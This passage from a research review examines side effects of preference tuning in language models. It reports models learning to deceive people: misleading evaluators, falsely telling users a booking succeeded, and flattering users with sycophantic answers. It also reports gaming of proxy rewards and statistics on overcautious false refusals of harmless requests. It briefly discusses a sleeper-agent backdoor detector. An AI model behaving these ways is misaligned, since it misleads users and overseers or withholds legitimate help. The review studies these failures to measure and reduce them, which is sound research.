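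Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that had worked on deliberate deception. Other researchers had trained a "sleeper agent" model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and a simple classifier on its internal activations separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method and searched for the best settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own tuned model. A sleeper agent is trained to switch between good and bad code, which gives a classifier a distinct signal to find, but a model whose errors only became more convincing may have no such switch.

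### Did the training set-up cause the result?

The strongest objection is that the models usually lacked the text they needed to answer the questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage. In terms of the formula, such a reward model approves right and wrong answers about equally, so accuracy adds almost nothing to the reward and only persuasion remains to optimize. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the tuned models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

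They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in their rerun of the original code. Missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve at reading, but the model and the prompts mattered too.

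The corrected experiment covers only the general reward model, and nobody has shown the resulting answers to human evaluators, so the false positive rate could still have risen. Even if it had risen from 47% to 70%, as in the original study, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because there were fewer wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming experiment, which they did not rerun. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

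Wen and colleagues say they deliberately limited the information, since human judges in a hurry cannot check long texts either. This rationale fairly describes some human feedback, but the original paper does not mention it. The experiment is best read as evidence about what happens when the reward cannot detect errors, not about RLHF in general. The original paper also supports this reading with another result, in which using true correctness as the reward improved accuracy and raised the false positive rate much less.

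The role of time pressure is less clear, because Wen and colleagues never varied the time limits. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators with 3 minutes could only search for the relevant parts. This may explain why they missed so many errors. But it cannot explain what the task-specific reward model rewarded, because the judgments used to train that model came from people with no time limit.

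### Training on simulated users

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on users' feedback can teach a model to mislead them. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment on this, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model for several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the current model held new conversations, and the team trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single ratings instead of comparisons.

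In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users reacted badly when told of the error, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, question whether the user really wanted the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of habits such as drug use or gambling, and the model learned to encourage those habits. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

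The team then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. Its average behaviour hardly changed, and its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity matched the original model's. Averaging the false positive rate over all evaluators could hide a similar problem.

Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model then made subtler attempts to talk users out of booking instead of falsely reporting success.

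Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and concede that one of the four settings is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common such users are.

### Claims that stop tracking the truth

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated customers as judges. A shopping assistant knew the features of three products, but the customer, played by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did not. The customer compared conversations as soon as they ended, before learning whether the purchase was any good. The team scored each outcome as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. During PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, customer satisfaction rose steadily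 while this score steadily fell, ending below zero.

A study with 200 people tested a remedy, showing the judge a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Participants talked to models tuned with DPO on either immediate ratings or ratings made with this hindsight. Their satisfaction right after the conversation was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-rating model and 3.69 for the hindsight model. Once they learned what they had bought, it dropped to 2.65 for the immediate-rating model but was 3.71 for the hindsight model. Buyers regretted 64% of their decisions with the immediate-rating model and 23% with the hindsight model.

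The same group examined the assistants tuned on immediate ratings more closely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They varied what the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often it claimed that the cheapest product had it:

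| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused or merely careless with the truth, they asked it multiple-choice questions about the same products and took the probability of "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

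1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 0 for a model that is honest or that always claims the opposite of what it believes, and near 1 for a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the beliefs stayed closer to the facts than the claims did.

True but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, also became more common after RLHF. Each one lowered the buyer's purchase score by 0.89 points, up from 0.49. An evaluator who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss them. The counts of misleading statements are less reliable than the counts of false claims, though, because human raters barely agreed on which answers were misleading.

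### What a dose-response study would need

Wen and colleagues measured human evaluators' error rates only before and after tuning, and *Machine Bullshit* counted false claims only at those two points. Nobody has plotted a human false positive rate at several optimization strengths. The curves from simulated customers and users suggest a gradual change, but a simulated judge may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

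The main obstacle to comparing several optimization strengths is the number of judgments needed. With n wrong answers, a false positive rate near 50% has a standard error of about 50/√n points. Comparing two strengths with 100 wrong answers each, as Wen and colleagues did, gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 20 points. If a rise of 24 points were spread evenly over six strengths, neighbouring strengths would differ by about 5 points, and detecting that would take about 1,600 wrong answers per strength. Evaluators also need to see right answers, or they will learn to reject everything, and including an equal number brings the total to 3,200 judgments per strength. At 3 minutes each, that is 160 hours per strength, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole study. Detecting only differences of 10 points or more would cut this to 800 judgments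 and 40 hours per strength. Using the same questions at every strength would reduce these numbers somewhat, though no evaluator should see a question twice.

A fair comparison uses only questions that the model gets wrong at every strength, and this set shrinks as more strengths are tested, especially if accuracy improves. Asking the model to argue for an assigned wrong answer would keep the set fixed, but would measure how persuasive the model can be instead of how often it misleads people unprompted. The study would also need accuracy and KL divergence at each strength, and several training runs with different random seeds. Repeating the judgments with a longer time limit would double the number of judgments, but would show how much time pressure affects the curve.

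## Varying the share of safety data: false refusals

Evaluators often prefer a refusal when a request is harmful, and a refusal contains no claim for them to check. Training on their judgments can teach a model to refuse too readily. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request as if it were harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. To study how false refusals grow, researchers usually vary the share of safety examples in the training data. In these examples, a user asks for something harmful and the model declines or gives a safe reply.

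Changing the share of safety data changes the training objective rather than how strongly the model is optimized for it. Doubling the number of safety examples affects the training loss much as doubling the weight of each one would, although new examples also add new content. Most of these experiments vary the share during supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward model or KL penalty, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

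### A toy model

Suppose the reward for answering a prompt is 1 − λ × perceived risk, and the reward for refusing is 0. A model that maximizes this reward refuses whenever the perceived risk exceeds 1/λ, where λ is the safety weight. Suppose also that perceived risk follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 0.1 for harmless prompts and 1 for harmful ones. Most harmless prompts then look safe, but a few look alarming. The model refuses a share exp(−10/λ) of the harmless prompts and exp(−1/λ) of the harmful ones:

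| Safety weight λ | False refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 4 | 8% | 78% |
| 8 | 29% | 88% |
| 16 | 54% | 94% |

False refusals rise smoothly with λ, although the curve looks as if it has a threshold somewhere above λ = 2. A test with 100 harmless prompts would find no false refusals at λ = 2 about half the time, which makes the later rise look even more sudden. Each added point of correct refusals also brings more false refusals at higher λ. Going from 2 to 4 adds 17 points of correct refusals and 7.5 points of false ones, while going from 8 to 16 adds 6 points of correct refusals and 25 points of false ones.

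Optimization strength determines how closely the model follows this rule. Under the ideal policy, tuning multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(t × (λ × risk − 1)), where t is the tilt strength. Suppose λ is 4 and the untuned policy refuses each prompt with probability 1%. The tuned policy then refuses 0.03% of harmless prompts more than half the time at a tilt strength of 2, 2.6% at 10 and 6.5% at 50. This share approaches 8% as t increases. If the untuned policy refused each prompt with probability 50%, the false refusal rate would instead fall towards 8%. Two teams with the same data mix can therefore get different false refusal rates if one optimizes harder.

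### Helpfulness against harmlessness in RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes this problem in models trained at Anthropic. Many of the early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The team concluded that it had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Late in training, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

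Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness, since a model can score very well on harmful requests just by recognizing them and writing "I can't answer that". The team's data collection made this worse because crowdworkers trying to provoke the model had picked the more harmful of two answers. The data therefore contained examples of what to avoid but none of an excellent reply, such as one that explains the problem and talks the user out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF partly solved the problem.

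Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind, so the two sets of judgments conflict. But for the largest model, multiplying the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten reduced its accuracy on helpfulness by only 1.5%. These experiments measured how well the reward models predicted human choices, but a reward model can predict them well and still score refusals too highly.

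### Two sweeps from 2023

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes training on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The report presents this as part of its work on RLHF, but the recipe it cites is the one for supervised fine-tuning. Even when all the safety examples were included, they made up only a tenth of the mix, so the total amount of training hardly changed.

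Safety scores improved greatly and the average helpfulness score stayed constant, but false refusals rose. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% (one refusal) to 0.05% (eight refusals). On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but are harmless, it rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more refusals. Refusals on one ordinary prompt in 2,000 are too rare to show up in the average helpfulness score.

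The toy model fits these figures fairly well. It predicts that extra safety weight shrinks the logarithm of the false refusal rate by the same factor for any set of harmless prompts. In Meta's sweep, the logarithm shrank by 22% for ordinary prompts and 31% for borderline ones, which is close given that the lowest rate is based on a single refusal.

Responses to different prompts changed at different shares of the safety data. When asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, the model gave jokes with a mild caution at 10%, refused but offered some gentler jokes at 25%, and gave no jokes at 50%. When invited to go for pizza in a message that called pineapple topping "an abomination", it gave friendly replies up to 50% and a lecture about respectful language at 100%. Averaged over many prompts, these separate changes form a gradual curve.

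In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5. Adding 100 safety examples already reduced harmful answers, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. With 2,000, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of the XSTest test. Standard benchmarks showed no loss of unrelated abilities, so they would not have revealed this problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that look dangerous.

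Safety examples made up about 9% of that largest mix, close to the 10% in Meta's mix, but false refusals were about twice as common as in Meta's results. The share alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect, which also depends on the test prompts, the starting model and the content of the examples.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) varied the share of general data in the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. As that share rose from 10% to 50%, false refusals fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, or from eleven to two of the 34 test prompts. They rose to 11.8% at a share of 60%, but this is only two more refusals, so the rise is less convincing than the decline. Safety began to worsen at a share of 40%, before false refusals reached their minimum.

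### How the test prompts set the rate

XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. They come in ten types, including double meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are slightly altered versions that are harmful, included to detect models that answer everything. The team read each reply and classed it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a warning followed by an answer.

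The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Full refusals ranged from 12% for questions about public figures and places to 96% for questions set in a safe context such as a game. Removing Meta's original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) lowered the full refusal rate to 14%. That drop was larger than the change across the entire range of safety data in Meta's sweep, although the two tests used different test prompts.

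By 2024, newer models answered nearly all of XSTest, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated harder prompts automatically. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

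Selecting prompts that models refuse guarantees a high rate. Results for Llama-3-8B, a Meta chat model from 2024, show how much the choice of prompts matters. The first three come from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, and the last from Cui and colleagues:

| Harmless prompts | False refusals |
|---|---|
| BOLD (text openings about demographic groups, from Wikipedia) | 2.8% |
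| XSTest | 4.2% |
| OR-Bench | 11.1% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 69.3% |

The hard subset may also contain some prompts that models should refuse. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset, and models would be especially likely to refuse them.

The measured effect of the share of safety data on false refusals depends on the test prompts and the grading rule. As the share increases, the false refusal rate may stay near zero on ordinary prompts, while on the hardest prompts it may start near its maximum and have little room to rise. Either test would make adding safety data look harmless. Many studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can miss indirect refusals. *FalseReject* (2025) instead grades replies as refusals,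 safe partial compliance or full compliance.

### Rates in recent models

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models, mostly of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generations. False refusals on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and models that refused more harmless prompts were no less likely to produce harmful content (a correlation of −0.03). Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful and harmless prompts across 32 models, but they counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, even a safe explanation. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only answers with harmful content.

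The models in both comparisons differ in much more than their safety data, so neither comparison gives a dose-response curve. The comparisons still show that a model can have low rates of both errors. Qwen2.5-7B falsely refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. But averages can hide narrow problems, such as Llama-3.1-8B refusing 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

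Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model, and describes very low rates for Claude Fable 5 on questions about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it put to Fable 5. Separate safety filters cause these refusals, so they reveal little about the effects of preference tuning. Tightening a filter's risk cut-off would raise false refusals even if nobody retrained the model. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic says that more than 95% of sessions never trigger the fallback to another model.

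### Do newer methods flatten the curve or shift it?

Safety data can cause false refusals even when every label is correct. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model during safety training. Harmful examples pushed the weights in very similar directions, so their effects added up. The combined update was closer in direction to one that would teach the model to refuse borderline prompts than to one that would teach it to answer them helpfully. Each extra harmful example therefore tends to make the model more likely to refuse borderline prompts too.

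In the toy model, this means that safety data raises the perceived risk of harmless prompts along with λ. The false refusal rate is exp(−1/(λm)), where m is the average perceived risk of harmless prompts, so it depends only on the product λm. A method that halves m cuts false refusals at λ = 8 from 29% to 8%, but the rate returns to 29% at λ = 16. Such a method shifts the curve but doesn't flatten it, because flattening requires that additional safety data stop raising λm.

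Many methods add borderline examples, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) credits a higher ratio of these examples with keeping false refusals low. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refuse harmless queries more often when their meaning is close to cues learned from harmful ones, and that harmless training data matched to those cues works better than general data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested a grid of mixtures and got the best balance with 1,200 safety and 1,200 borderline examples. The grid covered only 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples, which is too narrow a range to show whether the slope had changed.

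Chen and colleagues change the updates themselves with a method called GOAL, which finds the few directions that the harmful examples share and removes them from the updates for borderline prompts. GOAL also trains the model to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently. It reduced false refusals by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next-best method, with slightly better safety. But it leaves the updates from harmful examples intact, so they still push the model toward refusing borderline prompts. This suggests that GOAL shifts the false-refusal curve more than flattening it.

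Other methods change the safety replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement that the model will not help from the rationale for why the request is harmful. It finds that the refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals, and relates this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on superficial cues instead of meaning. In the toy model, leaving out the statement would flatten the curve only if additional rationales raised the product of λ and m more slowly than additional refusal statements do.

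*Think Before Refusal* (2025) also changed the content of the replies. It kept the safety examples but varied how many of them reason about the request before responding, raising that share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As the share rose, false refusals by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell consistently, with no loss of safety. The experiment varied the kind of safety data but not the amount, so it does not show how false refusals would change with ten times as many examples.

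The trade-off persists with ordinary safety data. When *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples while training two open models on mathematics problems, better safety generally came with more false refusals. However, safety deteriorated as the share of examples from one public dataset, BeaverTails, increased, perhaps because many of them were noisy. Plots against the share of safety data should therefore show both refusals of harmful prompts and false refusals, so that readers can tell whether the extra refusals came with any improvement in safety.

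## Comparisons across model sizes

Nearly all the dose-response curves so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems most people use. If size changes how much optimization a model can take before quality falls or side effects appear, curves from small models will poorly predict how large ones behave. In preference tuning, researchers can vary the size of either the reward model or the policy while holding the other fixed.

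### Larger reward models move the peak outwards

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and fitted their formulas for the gold reward separately to each size of proxy reward model. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly linearly with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, so only β, the coefficient that bends the curve downwards, changed with size, shrinking as the reward model grew.

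A small fall in β moves the peak a long way, because the reinforcement learning formula puts the peak at a distance of e^(α/β − 1). Suppose α is 1 and β falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size (these numbers are only an illustration):

| Reward model parameters | β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 million | 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
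| 300 million | 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 0.35 | 41 | 2.2 |

Each equal decrease in β moves the peak farther than the last, which makes extrapolation risky. If the trend continued to 30 billion parameters, β would be 0.30 and the peak would be at 106 nats, but if the trend flattened slightly and β were 0.33, the peak would be at 58 nats.

A later peak helps the rewarded quality but not necessarily anything else. In the example, a developer who always stops at the peak lets the policy drift more than five times as far with the largest reward model as with the smallest, so side effects that grow with KL, such as lost variety, can become larger. A larger reward model may also keep the flaws that cause a side effect. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the smallest and largest reward models favoured answers that agreed with the user on a similar share of prompts.

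The √(log M) rule of Aouad and colleagues, where M is the number of comparisons, fits the peak reward for all three of their proxy sizes. They fitted each size separately, so the curves have the same form but not the same coefficients. Their theoretical limit on the gain does not depend on the size of the reward model, because it assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A real reward model also gets some information about quality from pretraining, and a larger one probably gets more.

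### Is a larger reward model better only because it is more accurate?

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether the low loss came from more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this. If they are right, developers could easily predict a reward model's robustness from its size, because size predicts validation loss well. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a power law in the number of parameters explained 98.9% of the variation in validation loss. However, that loss measures only how well the reward models rank existing answers, not how well they withstand optimization.

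Newer evidence suggests that accuracy is not enough. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better, some of them after reasoning first. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, itself trained on votes on Reddit stories. They then tuned policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the winner of each.

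The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters also worked better for training policies after 250 steps of its own training than after 300, even though its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%. The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training.

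Larger judges generally led to higher peak ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, verdict-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak Elo ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons. With reasoning judges, the gains from size were less regular, and the 14-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly lower peak than the 8-billion-parameter one (1451 against 1507). All of these peaks came between steps 420 and 460 of runs that lasted about 460 steps, so they show that a larger judge can raise the peak, but not whether it delays it.

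The gold judge's preference may not match a reader's. A different judge with 235 billion parameters compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge 42 times, which is consistent with chance. Stories could also receive high ratings despite a severe loss of variety. In one run where the policy and the verdict-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

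### Larger policies gain less, but do they peak earlier?

Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on the KL at which overoptimization began, though one might expect a larger policy to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a reward model of 12 million. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from tuning, but gold reward peaked for both at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. A reward model of 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The larger policy also reached a lower KL in the same number of steps, so it would look slower to overoptimize on a plot against steps.

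One possible explanation treats tuning as updating a starting belief about which answers are good. On this view, a larger policy starts with a better model of the example answers that people wrote, but then updates in the same way as a smaller one.

If the gold reward peaks at the same KL but at a lower height, α and β must both have shrunk by the same proportion. Suppose a smaller policy follows the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, which puts its peak at 4 nats. A larger policy with both coefficients halved also peaks at 4 nats, but gains half as much. If side effects subtract 0.05 reward points per nat for either policy, the best stopping point is 2.8 nats for the smaller policy and 2.0 for the larger one. A developer who cares about side effects should therefore tune the larger policy less, even though the two gold rewards peak at the same KL.

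Raychev and colleagues obtained a different result with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters. Policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion policy at about step 320 and the 8-billion policy at about step 130. The largest policy had the highest peak but declined first. This pattern did not appear with verdict-only judges of the same size, under which larger policies scored higher and the 8-billion policy peaked at step 450.

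The larger policies may have exploited the reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment does not establish this. Nor does it directly contradict the 2022 finding, because one study measured optimization strength in KL and the other in steps. An 8-billion-parameter policy that drifted faster per step could peak after fewer steps but at the same KL as a smaller one. Reliable KL measurements for each run would settle the question, but the surviving KL records were smoothed or otherwise processed in ways that rule out the comparison.

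### In DPO, one model has both roles

In DPO the reward is implicit in the policy, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model drifted to much higher KL than the larger models at the same penalty weights, won fewer comparisons and started to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with the IPO loss.

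This fits the finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization. But all three sizes used the same learning rate and batch size, which may have been least suitable for the smallest model. The same penalty weight also led to different KL divergences at different sizes, so optimization strength differed between the models.

The smaller models also relied more on answer length. For each model's answers to new prompts, the team measured how much of the variation in the model's implicit reward could be explained by length. This share was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget learns simple features first.

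That would explain why answers lengthened so early in the DPO run of Park and colleagues, but it does not mean that answers get shorter again as the budget grows. If length contributes 1 unit of variance to the reward throughout, while the contribution of other features grows from 1 unit to 3, length's share falls from 50% to 25% even though the model favours long answers as strongly as before.

Pooling models of different sizes can also create a pattern that is absent within each size. Among the IPO models, those whose implicit reward ranked pairs of answers more accurately also won slightly more comparisons, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Within each size, accuracy did not predict the win rate.

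### Sycophancy and scale

Early studies found that larger models were more sycophantic. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on questions with no correct answer about politics, philosophy and language research. The user stated a view, and the team counted how often the model chose the matching option. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised sycophancy by 19.8%, and going from 62 to 540 billion raised it by another 10.0%. The second increase was about half as large as the first per doubling of parameters.

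Instruction tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often. None of these results involved preference tuning, so the study shows that model size and instruction tuning can increase sycophancy without it, but not how size changes the effect of preference tuning.

Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's view, which a model must be able to do to be sycophantic on this test. They also tried to reduce sycophancy by training the models on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion, and the effect varied with the models' ability. After this training, the larger models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 even when the user endorsed them, while the 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with every false sum. It may have known too little about which claims were true to learn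 the intended lesson.

Later results disagree about how model size affects sycophancy. According to Yao and colleagues, a blogger who repeated one of the early opinion tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy at any size, and a 2025 study of 17 models in long conversations found that larger models resisted pressure better. In their own tests, which included models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger base models were only slightly firmer in their answers. Suggestions moved the log-odds by similar amounts at every size, and later training added a similar amount of firmness. This agrees with their finding at 7 to 8 billion parameters that the training stage determines much of the behaviour.

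Two other studies from 2026 report that resistance grows with size, but neither isolates size:

- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small vision-language models that scored fantasy characters, and found a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. The reported p-value implies a sample of only six models.
- *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance in Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters grew roughly with the logarithm of size. Its resistance score was 2.59 for a 2-billion model and 13.09 for a 4-billion one, but the first belongs to the Qwen3.5 generation and the second to Qwen3, so their training differed as well.

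*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports the opposite trend on hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint. Stronger models followed the hint more often, while GPT-3.5 never did. On an easier set of 500 problems, however, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24% to 32% of the time, so it probably never followed the hint on the hard problems because it couldn't use it. In eight failures that the paper traced, the stronger model worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and gave the hint's value anyway.

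The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that trends with scale depend on the setting, with model family, preference data and test design as possible confounds. Question difficulty is another possible confound. Extra ability can raise measured sycophancy on questions far beyond a small model and lower it on questions that a large model can answer easily.

### What else changes with size

Larger models usually have different baseline rates of a behavior, and this alone can change the apparent effect of tuning. Suppose a small model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and a large one 5% of the time, and tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, in both. The small model's rate rises by 24 points to 54%, and the large model's by 7.5 points to 12.5%. The factor p(1 − p) in the covariance formula has the same effect, because it is smaller when p is near 0 or 1. A plot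 of percentage points would suggest that the large model resists tuning better, but a plot of log-odds would show the same shift in both.

Models of different sizes also tend to differ in their training data and in how much supervised fine-tuning they received. PaLM has two versions with 62 billion parameters, one of them trained for longer. After instruction tuning, the remedy of Wei and colleagues reduced agreement with users' opinions by 4.7% in one and 10.0% in the other. The reduction in the 8-billion-parameter model was 8.8%, so the two larger models differed more from each other than either did from the smaller one. Differences in training can therefore hide or imitate an effect of size.

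Other side effects have received much less attention. An earlier comparison of released models found that larger ones lost fewer unrelated skills during instruction tuning, but it did not vary the strength of preference tuning. The experiments on human evaluators used policies of only one size. No study has measured calibration at several strengths of preference tuning for each of several model sizes, and the tests of output variety across sizes mainly compare models before and after tuning.

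The largest policy in the overoptimization sweeps has 8 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the 235-billion-parameter judge that Raychev and colleagues used to check their results. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and advise caution in extrapolating. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and expect that the scaling laws may break down for models that can.
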